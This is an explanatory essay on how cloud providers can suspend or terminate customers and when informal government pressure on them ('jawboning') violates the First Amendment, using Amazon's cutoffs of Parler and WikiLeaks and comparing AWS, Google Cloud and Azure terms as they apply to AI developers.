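# Cloud Provider Cutoffs and Informal Government Pressure, from Parler to AI Workloads

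## Cloud providers, their customers and the law on official pressure

A cloud provider owns computers in large data centres and rents out their use over the internet. Its customers run websites, databases and AI systems on those machines, under contracts that let the provider stop the service, sometimes within hours. Amazon did this to the social network Parler in January 2021. Government officials regulate the big providers, buy from them and can make trouble for them, so an official's phone call about an unwelcome customer may influence a provider even when no law requires it to comply. In the United States, the legality of such a call depends largely on the First Amendment to the Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, and on rules about who may bring a case to court.

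### What a provider rents out

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes several kinds of service. The one that matters most for AI is infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents processing power, storage and networks and installs whatever software it likes. The customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, while the provider controls the underlying hardware.

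Two features in Mell and Grance's account help explain why a cutoff can be fast. Customers obtain and release machines with little or no contact with the provider's staff, and the provider meters and controls use as it happens. Mell and Grance rightly present these features as conveniences, but a system that can assign a thousand machines without anyone on site can presumably withdraw them the same way.

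An AI workload is either a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or a finished model serving users. Both can need many specialised chips, which developers often rent. If a training run stops, the developer loses time but can usually resume from a saved copy, provided it can still reach its storage and find other chips. Users of a public model lose service as soon as the model stops running.

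*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports figures from the share prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and a further $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. It has also committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, of which at least $389.9 billion, or about 82 per cent, will go to Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. An official could therefore reach most of the cloud computing Anthropic has on order by contacting four companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. A developer that owned its buildings and chips would be harder to cut off through informal pressure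 on a provider.

### Three ways a workload can stop

Suppose an official in a federal department calls a cloud provider about a customer, an AI developer whose chief executive has been publicly attacking one of the department's programmes. The next morning, the developer's model stops responding to users.

The host may have acted without official pressure. Cloud contracts commonly include an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service, and the host's staff may have found a breach before any official contacted them. The host can then suspend the developer's service while the contract continues, or terminate the contract.

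The host may have acted because of the call. In October 2025, the US Attorney General demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting immigration enforcement, and Apple then removed it, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represents the app's creator.

The call may also have been a courtesy before a formal order, such as a court injunction or a regulator's directive under a statute. The host must obey such an order or face penalties.

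A developer may be unable to tell whether its host chose to cut it off or did so because an official asked, since the notice can cite the same policy clause either way. Calvert (2026) notes in *The Jawbone Act* that a statute restricting speech is public and courts can review it promptly, whereas officials often apply informal pressure through private calls, emails and closed-door conversations. A formal order is the hardest for the host to refuse, but it also gives the customer the most to challenge, usually a dated document that states the legal power claimed. Even a secret order has to rest on some law. An official who lacks the legal power, or would rather not have a judge examine it, therefore has a reason to apply pressure informally.

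### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", but courts apply it to all federal and state officials. It does not generally limit what private parties do, according to *Online Content Moderation and Government Coercion*, a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. So if the host dropped the developer because the host's own directors disliked the chief executive's politics, the developer has no First Amendment claim against the host. It may have a claim for breach of contract, depending on what the contract allows. Social media companies have their own First Amendment right to decide which posts users see, as EFF points out, but it is less clear whether a company that rents out servers has a similar right.

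Constitutional rights apply only against state action, which is conduct that the law attributes to government. Private conduct counts as state action only in narrow circumstances. A company's conduct may count if the company exercises a power that traditionally belongs to the state alone. The Supreme Court has held that providing a forum for speech is not such a power, and renting out servers seems even further from one. A company's conduct may also count if the government compels it, or is so entangled in the company's work that the two are hard to tell apart.

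If the official's telephone call compelled the host to cut off the developer, the developer could argue that the cutoff was the government's act. Courts have not settled how much pressure this requires. In litigation over federal pressure on social media companies, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted either coercion or significant encouragement as enough. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on other grounds in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) and expressed no view on the test.

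The developer has a more direct claim against the official, though. The official already acts for the government, so the claim can focus on whether the official coerced the host during the call or only tried to persuade it.

### When a request becomes a threat

The usual word for such calls is jawboning. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, defines it as officials informally pressing others, usually companies, to take steps that the officials cannot or do not want to compel. An early use dates from the 1960s, when critics accused President Kennedy of threatening steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to keep their prices down. That dispute did not involve speech, but today people mostly use the word for pressure on companies that carry other people's speech. Bambauer (2024), in *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang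 Disguised by a Whimper*, prefers a narrower definition, government enforcement through informal channels where the authority behind it is in doubt.

Jawboning can be lawful or unlawful. In testimony to a Senate committee, Volokh (2025) distinguished officials who persuade, helped by the credibility of their office, from officials who coerce by hinting at what their office can do to the listener. Persuasion is generally lawful, and so is harsh criticism. Coercion, meaning a threat of official harm, violates the First Amendment when an official uses it to suppress or punish protected speech.

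The distinction goes back to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 Supreme Court case. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes how a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it thought objectionable for minors. The commission told them that local police also had the lists, and reminded them of its duty to recommend cases for prosecution. Police officers then followed up. Although the commission had no power to punish anyone, the Court found a "system of informal censorship". The justices unanimously reaffirmed the principle in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator who allegedly pressed insurers to drop the gun-rights group.

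Small changes to the imagined call can therefore change the answer. If the official tells the host that the developer's account is sending out malicious software, and offers the logs, the official is providing information that the host would probably welcome. Volokh, who was one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo*, gives a similar example from journalism: a national security official may tell a news outlet that a story would endanger intelligence sources, admit that the government cannot compel the outlet, and ask it to hold the story.

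An official's outright request to drop a customer can also be lawful. In 1980 the head of New York City's Human Resources Administration wrote to department stores urging them not to carry a board game about living on welfare. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, found no violation. The official had no enforcement authority over the stores, and Volokh asks how the case would have looked if a sheriff had sent the letter.

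In 2015, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard asking them to stop letting customers use their cards to buy ads on Backpage.com, which carried ads for sex-related services. A strategy memo from the sheriff's staff had proposed "reminders" of the card companies' own potential liability, including for money laundering, and the letter alluded to that liability. The Seventh Circuit, another appeals court, concluded that the sheriff had meant to compel the companies to act. On this reasoning, the developer's case is much stronger if the official who calls the host runs an agency that can investigate it and mentions that power.

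An official can coerce a host without having direct power over it, however. The borough president of Staten Island, who did not regulate billboards, once complained to a billboard company about an anti-gay message and noted that the company derived "substantial economic benefits" from its billboards there. The Second Circuit held in 2003 that a jury could still find an implicit threat. A jury might likewise find one if an official remarks on how much a host earns from the department's contracts. An offer of leniency can also be coercive. In *Vullo*, the regulator allegedly offered to overlook unrelated infractions if an insurer stopped serving gun groups, and the Supreme Court treated this as an allegation of coercion whether the offer was a threat or an inducement.

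The official's purpose also matters. If the department wants a training run stopped because its engineers think it is dangerous, and not because of the chief executive's remarks, the rule against coerced suppression of speech may not apply. The developer would then need another argument, for instance that the official had no legal authority over the run. If the purpose is to punish the remarks, the official cannot defend the pressure by arguing that a hosting contract is an ordinary commercial arrangement. The regulator in *Vullo* made that argument about insurance and lost. A real breach by the customer does not automatically clear the official either, since the claim in *Vullo* survived even though some of the NRA-endorsed insurance was conceded to be illegal.

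Many calls would be harder to classify than these. Volokh borrows an idea from labour law, where courts judge an employer's remarks about unions in light of the workers' economic dependence on the employer, because dependent workers pick up hints that a disinterested listener would ignore. Regulated companies may hear their regulators in much the same way. Bambauer adds that intermediaries have less incentive to defend speech that is not their own, and may answer to several regulators at once. A large host weighing one customer's fees against its relations with the government could give in to a fairly mild request, so compliance alone is weak evidence that the official threatened anything.

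### Who can sue

Lakier reads *Vullo* to mean that an official who threatens or bribes a company to make it suppress speech violates the First Amendment even if the attempt fails. The official in the example may therefore have acted unlawfully, even though the host refused and the model kept running. The developer would still struggle to establish standing, which federal courts require. The Supreme Court said in *Murthy* that a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, is traceable to the defendant's conduct, and would be redressed by a ruling in the plaintiff's favour.

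If the host did cut the developer off, the injury is clear, but traceability is harder to show because the host makes its own decisions. If it opened a review of the developer's account on Monday and the official called on Wednesday, the host was arguably already moving toward a cutoff. The *Murthy* plaintiffs had this problem because the social media companies had begun to restrict their posts on COVID-19 before the officials sent the messages at issue. If instead the host renewed the contract on Monday, took the call on Wednesday and ended the service on Thursday under a rule it had never enforced before, those facts suggest that the call led to the cutoff.

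Government pressure may be easier to detect when a cloud host cuts off a customer than when a social network removes a post. Social networks routinely remove posts under their own rules, but suddenly expelling a large paying customer is unusual enough to need an explanation. The developer must first find out that an official called the host, however, and the people who know what the official said work for the host, which has little reason to challenge the government. Even good access to documents may not be enough. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had a record of more than 26,000 pages, as EFF notes, and lost because the evidence did not connect particular officials to particular removals.

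Standing also depends on what the developer asks the court for. If it seeks money for a past cutoff, it has mostly established standing once it can trace the cutoff to the official. If it seeks an order against further pressure, it must show a real and immediate threat that the pressure will happen again, and that the host would behave differently once the official stopped. The host might not, if it has since rented the chips to someone else or decided that the developer isn't worth the trouble. A lawsuit can easily outlast the workload it was meant to protect, so any developer that rents its computers needs to know how quickly a provider can cut off an AI customer and how far officials may press it to do so.

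## Amazon's cutoffs of Parler in 2021 and WikiLeaks in 2010

Amazon stopped hosting Parler about 31 hours after telling the company it would. Parler had been a customer of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), since June 2018, and its website and apps ran on AWS machines. The case is well documented because Parler sued within hours and both companies had to file evidence. It is less useful for studying government pressure, since Parler sued only Amazon. A senator's staff did contact Amazon the day before it cut off WikiLeaks in December 2010, but WikiLeaks did not sue and little evidence came out.

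### How Amazon cut Parler off

Parler called itself a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as little as possible. *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says* (O'Brien, 2021) describes a system in which volunteer "jurors" flagged problem posts and voted on whether to remove them. Parler's contract with AWS made it responsible for what its users posted. AWS's acceptable-use policy barred illegal and harmful uses, along with content that was abusive "or otherwise objectionable", a very broad standard.

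According to Amazon, members of the public began reporting Parler posts that encouraged violence in November 2020. Amazon Web Services told two members of Congress, in its *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021), that it sent Parler several notices from that month on and tried for weeks to get it to comply. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Two days later, Twitter and Facebook banned Trump, many people expected him to move to Parler, and installations of Parler's app rose by 355 per cent, by Parler's account. Parler later admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence" and blamed the surge for its failure to deal with them.

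Amazon emailed its notice on 9 January, at 5:19 pm by Parler's account. It said it had reported 98 examples of violent posts to Parler over the past several weeks, that much of the reported content was still up, and that Parler's new plan to moderate with volunteers would not work. It also said Parler "poses a very real risk to public safety". Service would stop at 11:59 pm the next day, but Amazon promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move elsewhere. Parler says the cutoff came at about 12:10 am on 11 January.

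In its *Complaint* (2021), which opened a second lawsuit that March, Parler gives a different account of the preceding days. It alleges that AWS told it on 7 January to consider an earlier complaint "resolved", then flagged 75 posts and comments on 8 January and another 33 on 9 January. Parler says it deleted all of them. The total of 108 for those two days is hard to reconcile with Amazon's count of 98 over several weeks. If Parler's figures are roughly right, most of the warnings came at the very end, and there were relatively few during the weeks of effort that Amazon described to Congress. However, 108 deletions would have made little difference to a backlog of 26,000.

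Allegations by Parler's former chief executive, John Matze, also cast doubt on the company's claim that it was willing and able to clean up the platform. Matze says Parler pushed him out, and he sued the company and some of its owners in Nevada. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), he alleges that Apple suspended the app because Parler had not done enough to keep people from using it to incite violence, and that the scheme to remove him arose from his objections to letting violent extremists abuse the platform. As a dismissed executive, he has obvious reasons to say this.

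A social network can delete a single post, but a server host mostly cannot. Techdirt's *A Few More Thoughts On The Total Deplatforming Of Parler* argues that Amazon's only real option was to remove the entire service. Amazon told Congress that it had suspended only the services that made the site publicly available and had left the account and some other services alone, but Parler's users still lost access to the whole site.

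Amazon rarely cut off customers over content. It has millions of customers, and in 2020 it acted against content or resources on about 75 accounts, excluding cases of spam, malware and phishing. It also told Congress that it had not terminated any customer over content since 2017, because its practice is to suspend them instead.

### The request for an injunction

Parler sued in federal court in Seattle on the morning of 11 January. *Parler sues Amazon over removal from servers after Capitol riot* (Dolmetsch and Day, 2021) described the suit that day as an antitrust case, though Parler also claimed breach of contract and tortious interference (wrongfully disrupting someone's business with others). Parler asked the court to issue an emergency order before hearing from Amazon. Its lawyers had not certified that they had tried to notify Amazon, so the judge, Barbara Rothstein, made them do so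 and set a timetable. Amazon replied on 12 January, Parler answered on 13 January, and Rothstein heard both sides by video on 14 January. By then everyone was treating the request as a motion for a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds matters in place until the case is decided.

She refused it on 21 January. That is quick for a federal court, but Parler had by then been off AWS for ten days.

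In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Rothstein set out the test for a preliminary injunction from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court case. A party must show that it is likely to win its case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of fairness tips its way, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also allows an injunction when a party raises only "serious questions" about the merits, if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour and it meets the other requirements.

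The first requirement for a preliminary injunction is that the plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits. A judge who finds that success is unlikely can deny the injunction without considering the other factors, but Rothstein considered them anyway because of the gravity of the issues.

Parler's antitrust claim rested on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Parler argued that Amazon had cut it off to help Twitter, which had signed a large AWS contract the month before. As proof, it pointed out that Amazon had left Twitter alone although Twitter's users posted similar things. But Parler had no evidence that the two companies had ever discussed it, and an AWS executive swore that, as far as the executive knew, they never had. The executive also swore that Twitter's main feed did not yet run on AWS, so Amazon could not have suspended it.

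This last point was narrower than it sounds, because Parler's later complaint quotes an Amazon press release saying that Twitter had used AWS for storage, computing and databases for more than a decade. But whether Amazon treated the two customers alike matters little without proof of an agreement, and Rothstein called Parler's evidence "dwindlingly slight". Techdirt's *Judge Easily Rejects Parler's Demands To Have Amazon Reinstate Parler* adds a weakness that she did not mention. Matze had told the court that Parler approached at least six very large hosting companies, all of which turned it down. That suggests a market with plenty of competitors, which weakens an antitrust claim.

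### Why the 30-day clause did not help Parler

The contract claim looked stronger at first. Section 7.2(b)(i) of the agreement let either party terminate it if the other committed a material breach that "remains uncured for a period of 30 days from receipt of notice". Parler said Amazon first notified it of a material breach only hours before cutting it off, and so never gave it 30 days to fix the breach.

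Amazon relied on the next clause, section 7.2(b)(ii), which let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice", with no chance to cure, whenever it had "the right to suspend under Section 6". Section 6 let AWS suspend a customer's access to all or part of the service, also "immediately upon notice", on several grounds, including that AWS had determined the customer was "in breach of this Agreement".

Together, the clauses allowed Amazon to suspend Parler immediately for any breach, and to terminate the agreement immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Amazon would have had to wait 30 days only if it chose the slower way to terminate. Section 4.2 required Parler to "ensure" that neither its content nor its users' use of that content violated AWS's policies, and Parler did not deny that some posts did. Rothstein therefore found the claim unlikely to succeed.

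The parties also disagreed about whether Amazon had suspended Parler's account, as Amazon said, or terminated it. Parler called it a termination because Amazon had told it to take its data elsewhere, which suggested that the cutoff was permanent. Rothstein thought the difference did not matter at that stage because the contract allowed either step in the same circumstances.

In its second lawsuit, Parler now denied that it had breached the contract at all. It argued that "ensure" could not mean no forbidden post would ever appear, because no moderation system achieves that and because AWS had known for two years how Parler moderated without calling the method a violation. It also argued that courts read unclear terms in a form contract against the company that drafted them. These seem to me the better arguments, or at least ones Rothstein had not had to answer in January.

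Parler's other two arguments were weaker. It said that Amazon's reading made the 30-day clause pointless, since Amazon could always use the faster clause. But the 30-day clause applied to "either party", so a customer that wanted to leave over a breach by Amazon would still need it. Parler also said that the reading was absurd because it let Amazon drop a customer over one bad post. The terms were harsh, but such terms are common between businesses, and courts usually enforce them.

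*Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, concedes that the result felt unfair because the contract had a notice period. It adds that hosting contracts generally let the host suspend or terminate service for breach of an acceptable-use policy, and that the host typically decides what counts as a breach.

Winning on this point would have gained Parler little more than 30 days, because by Parler's own reading, Amazon could end the contract for convenience with 30 days' notice. That time would still have been valuable to a company that needed to move its whole service, as it would be to an AI developer looking for other chips. Current contracts may be worded differently, but under terms like Parler's, an AI developer would face much the same risk, because it also cannot fully prevent its users from breaking the host's rules.

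Parler's interference claim failed along with its contract claim. Under Washington law, Parler had to show, among other things, that Amazon had disrupted its business for an improper purpose or by improper means. A company that exercises its legal rights in good faith does not interfere improperly, and Parler had little more than speculation to suggest that Amazon had acted in bad faith.

### Harm, and what the ruling left open

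Parler told the court that the cutoff threatened it with "extinction". Courts generally reserve injunctions for irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair, and the threat of going out of business can qualify. Rothstein accepted that Parler's injuries might be irreparable but made no finding. She noted that Parler had weakened its case by admitting that money could compensate for much of the harm.

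In balancing the hardships, Rothstein accepted that Parler might lose more money than Amazon. She weighed this against Amazon's interest, two weeks after the Capitol riot, in keeping its machines from being used to promote violence. Amazon had also raised the safety of its staff, and BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that two Amazon executives described Parler users threatening delivery drivers, Amazon facilities and executives. Rothstein rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making Amazon host such posts. Parler said it was already building a better moderation system, but an injunction would have put the site back up before that system was ready.

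The ruling was not final, and Rothstein said she was not dismissing Parler's claims. She ruled before discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents. Nobody outside Amazon had seen its internal emails about Parler.

The judge also did not decide anything about government pressure. Parler made no First Amendment claim, and she observed that it could not have made one against a private company like Amazon. She did not discuss Amazon's defense under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many lawsuits over content. The ruling's most important limit may be that Parler did not contest the breach. A customer with a real argument that it had followed the rules would start from a better position, although the contract let AWS act on its own determination.

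### Parler's return and the later lawsuits

Parler initially survived the cutoff, and by the day of the ruling it had a partial presence on the web. O'Brien reports that it kept its internet registration through Epik, a US company that had previously hosted the message board 8chan, and used DDoS-Guard, a company with owners listed as living in Russia, for protection against attacks. MyNorthwest reports that the full service, including the website and app, returned in mid-February on machines run by SkySilk, a cloud company in Los Angeles. Parler had been down for about five weeks.

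Refusals by large hosts slowed Parler down, and so did its own software, which it had written to work with AWS's technology. Parler blamed the refusals partly on Amazon's publicity, alleging that Amazon had leaked the notice to BuzzFeed, which published it within an hour of the email. It also said that AWS had kept trying to sell it further services that would have made leaving even harder. Goldman, commenting on his blog, has little sympathy because, in his view, Parler chose to rely on a single supplier for an essential service and took the ordinary risk of doing so.

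Data Center Dynamics reports that in 2022 Parler set up a new parent company, Parlement Technologies, to build what it called an "uncancelable" web. When another set of owners planned a relaunch in late 2023, they told Fortune (2023) that they would use a private cloud and no longer rely on AWS. This is feasible for a social network with few users, but doing the same for a large AI model costs far more.

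Parler never got a court to order its return to AWS. On 2 March 2021 it dropped its federal suit and filed a new one in Washington state court, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*. The new suit sought money rather than a return to AWS, and its 15 counts included breach of contract, defamation and unfair trade practices. Law Street Media's *Parler Voluntarily Dismisses Federal Suit Against Amazon Web Services* reports that Parler dropped the first suit without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again, and that Amazon moved the second suit to federal court the next day.

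Parler objected to the move, and Rothstein eventually sent the case back to state court in King County, The Chronicle reported. She sealed the order to protect information about who owned Parler. There seems to be no later published ruling on the merits, so it is unclear how the case ended. Parler's former owner filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. *Ex-Parler Owner Confirms Ch. 11 Liquidation Plan* (Zigterman, 2025) reports that a judge approved its liquidation plan in August 2025.

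### Whether officials pressed Amazon over Parler

On the evening of 8 January, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, tweeted that Amazon should deny services to Parler until 21 January unless the company committed to removing all posts inciting violence around the presidential inauguration. Amazon sent Parler its suspension notice about a day later. Parler quotes the tweet in its second complaint and adds that "AWS obliged".

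Amazon was already raising violations with Parler before Khanna's request, although the timing of the cutoff is suggestive. It had been reporting posts to Parler since November, and its notice refers to a telephone call with Parler on 8 January about repeated violations. Khanna had also asked for something different, a pause of under two weeks that Parler could avoid with a promise. Amazon set no end date and had already concluded that Parler could not keep such a promise.

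Parler also describes a longer campaign by Democrats in Congress. It cites a 2019 remark by Jerry Nadler, then chair of the House Judiciary Committee, about large technology companies: "Let's see what happens by just pressuring them." Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, testified to a House antitrust panel in July 2020, and the panel's later report proposed sweeping measures against the big platforms. Days before the cutoff, two elections in Georgia gave Democrats control of the Senate as well. Parler concludes that Amazon wanted to please the incoming government.

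That may be partly true. A company facing antitrust proposals has reason to avoid a fight with the people who will vote on them. But the pressure was general, most of it concerned social media companies, and Amazon kept hosting Parler through nearly all of it. Other officials pressed other companies. Fox News' *Parler CEO calls censorship of his social media platform 'sick' and 'evil'* (2021) reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had urged Apple and Google to act, and doesn't mention Amazon. Parler named other possible motives, including unrest among Amazon's employees, complaints from large customers and the Twitter contract.

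Amazon made its denial in an April 2021 letter to Representative Ken Buck and Senator Mike Lee, both Republicans. They had asked whether Amazon consulted anyone outside the company before the decision, and Amazon answered "No." It gave the same answer when asked whether it had informed anyone outside before the decision became public. These answers don't rule out contact from an official, since a company can receive a call without consulting the caller. Buck and Lee did not directly ask, in any of their 33 questions, whether an official had contacted Amazon about Parler.

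The public evidence shows one public request and much general political pressure, but no private call and no threat tied to Parler. Khanna could not himself prosecute or fine Amazon, and he mentioned no consequence for refusal in his tweet. His request looks like persuasion rather than coercion, and Parler did not argue otherwise in court. In its second complaint, Parler stated that Amazon had not acted under any federal or state law and that Parler sought nothing from any official. Parler may have wanted to keep the case in state court, which a claim about federal officials would have made harder.

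### WikiLeaks in December 2010

On 28 November 2010, WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing material from a collection of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. When attackers flooded its site with traffic, it moved to rented AWS servers. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, saw news reports about the move and contacted Amazon on 30 November. According to the committee's spokeswoman, they asked, among other things, whether Amazon planned to take the site down. The next morning Amazon told them it had stopped hosting WikiLeaks.

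Lieberman announced the cutoff himself, saying he wished Amazon had acted earlier. He called on every other company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it and said he would ask Amazon more about its dealings with the group.

Amazon responded on 2 December that reports that a government inquiry had prompted its decision were inaccurate. It also denied that the attacks on the site were the reason. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service in more than one way. The terms required customers to own or control the rights to their content, and Amazon said WikiLeaks clearly did not control the rights to classified cables. They also prohibited content that would injure anyone, and Amazon did not believe WikiLeaks could have redacted so many documents carefully enough to protect the people named in them.

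Both reasons are debatable. US copyright law does not protect works of the federal government, so it is unclear whose rights WikiLeaks was infringing. WikiLeaks had also released only a small part of the collection by then, and was working with newspapers that removed some names. But the second reason, at least, rested on a plausible reading of a broad clause, and a host can act on a plausible breach without having the stronger argument.

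Lieberman's staff did not create the breach, if there was one. Their call may have drawn Amazon's attention to it, persuaded Amazon to enforce a rule it would otherwise not have enforced, or arrived while Amazon was already deciding. Amazon could have cited the same terms in each case, so it is hard to prove that the call caused the cutoff. Amazon's denial could even be sincere if the employees who made the decision were thinking mainly about the terms, but would not have been thinking about them that week without the call.

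The order of events is more helpful, and it differs between the two cases. Amazon had sent Parler warnings for weeks before Khanna's tweet, while there appears to be no public record of Amazon warning WikiLeaks before Lieberman's staff called. Lieberman also had more leverage than Khanna, since a committee chair can call hearings and issue subpoenas with the committee's backing. The call likely affected at least the timing of the WikiLeaks cutoff. That inference rests on the sequence of events, however, and a court would want more evidence, particularly since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on tracing an injury to an official.

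Tableau Software, a smaller company, hosted charts that summarised the cables without reproducing their text. It removed the charts and said publicly that it had done so in response to Lieberman's request. Even with that statement, a claim against Lieberman would have been difficult, because he had publicly asked companies to stop doing business with WikiLeaks without saying what would happen to those that refused.

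## What cloud contracts let providers do to AI customers

AWS has rewritten the termination clause that Parler fought over in 2021. Under the *AWS Customer Agreement* that AWS (2026) posted in June, it can still suspend a customer immediately, but it can terminate over the same problem only if the customer cannot fix it or has not fixed it within 30 days of the suspension. AWS's *What's Changed*, a log of amendments, does not list this change, though several entries from 2022 and 2023 describe rewrites that make the agreement easier to read. An AI developer in Parler's position would still go offline at once, but it would usually have 30 days to fix the problem before AWS could terminate its account.

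Another clause in the same agreement lets AWS terminate immediately "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities".

### The standard terms

Google and Microsoft also publish standard terms. Google (2026) last revised the June version of its *Google Cloud Terms of Service* in September and October. Microsoft sells its Azure cloud under more than one agreement, and the *Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement* on its website dates from March 2019, so newer customers may have different terms.

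| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure (2019 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Security risk, harm to systems, possible liability or fraud, material breach, unpaid fees, insolvency | Breach of the acceptable-use policy or other use restrictions, threat to the service or its customers, suspected intrusion, legal requirement, late payment | Breach of the acceptable-use policy or other terms, unpaid fees, risk of unauthorised access to data, unanswered infringement claim |
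| Notice before suspension | None beyond the notice itself; two business days for most prohibited content | 24 hours to correct an acceptable-use violation; none on most other grounds | Prior notice unless Microsoft reasonably sees a need to act at once; 30 days for non-payment |
| Time to fix a breach before termination | 30 days, unless the customer cannot fix it | 30 days, unless Google judges that the customer cannot fix it | 60 days from suspension |
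| Termination without a breach | 30 days' notice; immediate to comply with law or government requests | 30 days' notice; immediate if Google reasonably believes the service would break the law | No general right to end a paid subscription early |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees for the services concerned | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, direct damages only |
| Stored data | 30 days to retrieve it after termination for convenience; no such promise after termination for cause or at a government's request | Marked for deletion after nine months' suspension; access ends on termination | Possible deletion 60 days after suspension |

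Google's 24-hour rule protects customers less than it appears to. Despite this rule, the terms let Google suspend a customer immediately for breaching any of a list of restrictions, one of which prohibits using the service in violation of the acceptable-use policy. A customer could reasonably object that this reading makes the 24-hour rule meaningless, but its service would already be suspended. Google also weakened the right to cure in September. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records that Google may now terminate immediately if it "reasonably determines" that a customer's material breach is incurable.

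AWS's shorter notice period for content is in a separate document, the *AWS Service Terms*. There, AWS (2026) agrees to notify a customer of prohibited content and allow two business days to remove it before AWS acts. The Service Terms override the main agreement where the two conflict, so a customer could argue that AWS must wait the two days. AWS would presumably answer that it was suspending for a security risk or a material breach, for which the main agreement requires no wait.

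Microsoft's terms are the mildest of the three on paper. A suspension must cover the minimum necessary part of the service and last only as long as the reason for it. But if a customer has not fully dealt with the problem after 60 days, Microsoft may terminate service and delete all the customer's data with no retention period.

The liability caps matter less to a large AI developer than the exclusions. A cap of twelve months' fees could run to billions of dollars, but all three providers exclude liability for lost revenue, which is most of what a developer loses when its model goes down. AWS also excludes liability for "the value of your content" and for the unavailability of its services. A developer whose only copy of a model disappeared therefore could not recover the model's value, unless the law overrides the exclusion. AWS lifts its limits for customers in the European Union in cases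 of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Customers of its US company must take most disputes to arbitration, but the arbitrator can order AWS to restore service.

### Whether an informal request is enough

AWS's government clause probably covers informal requests. It lists "the law" and "requests" as alternatives, so a request presumably need not have legal force. Elsewhere in the agreement, AWS promises not to hand over customers' data except to comply with the law or "a binding order of a governmental body". AWS could have used the same wording in the government clause if it had wanted to require a binding order before terminating a customer.

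A customer could reply that a company "complies" only with something it has to obey, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the word "requests". The customer could also argue that one official is not a governmental entity. That might stop a provider from relying on a congressman's tweet, such as the one about Parler, or on a call from a senator's staff, but probably not on a letter from a federal department.

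The Service Terms also mention government requests, but give them a narrower effect. A governmental "order or request" lets AWS remove prohibited content without prior notice or the two-day wait, but AWS must still reasonably believe that the content breaks the law, infringes someone's rights or violates a material term.

Google's wording is stricter. Google can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires it to, and terminate immediately if it reasonably believes that continuing would break the law. A request from an official doesn't meet either condition by itself. An official who told Google that a customer was breaking export controls might get further, because the official would be giving Google grounds for a reasonable belief. Microsoft's 2019 list of grounds for suspension doesn't include legal compliance or government requests, so under those terms Microsoft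 would have to find a breach.

A provider under pressure may not need a government clause to cut off a customer. AWS can suspend a customer if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to "any third party" or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. A regulator who hints at liability has arguably created that ground. AWS also reserves the right to enforce a rule it has previously ignored, so years of tolerance don't protect the customer. Both AWS and Google can also terminate on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, which would let them drop an unwelcome customer without citing a clause the customer could dispute.

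None of this protects an official who coerces a provider into using one of these clauses to punish speech.

### Rules written for AI

Much of the AI-specific language applies to customers who use the provider's own AI products. The AWS Service Terms require anyone using AI services that AWS provides, including other companies' models, to follow the AWS Responsible AI Policy. Google added a clause on generative AI to the suspension section of its terms in October 2024, according to its change log. It runs automated tools to detect abuse of its generative AI services and may log a customer's prompts to check for a violation. According to ConductAtlas, an October 2026 update extended Google's use restrictions to "AI Agents", programs that carry out tasks for a user. For example, customers now may not use these agents for high-risk activities or in breach of export controls.

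A developer that rents plain machines and installs its own model is mostly subject to the general rules instead of these, and the general rules may be worse for it. The AWS security clause could cover a model that is good at finding flaws in other people's software, since the "third party" at risk doesn't have to be an AWS customer. Google's equivalent is narrower, protecting only Google's services, its infrastructure, and its other customers and their users.

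AWS can also suspend a customer if "any End User" is in material breach. If that term includes chatbot users, as seems likely, a developer with millions of users probably always has some in breach. Parler could delete posts, but an AI developer that blocks a user or retrains a model still cannot recall instructions the model has already given.

### What a suspension stops

When Google suspends a project, running workloads shut down and users lose access to the project, according to its guidance for suspended projects. The owner gets an email explaining how to appeal. According to Google's support pages, staff answer most appeals within two business days, and Google can suspend a project without warning over an emergency security problem.

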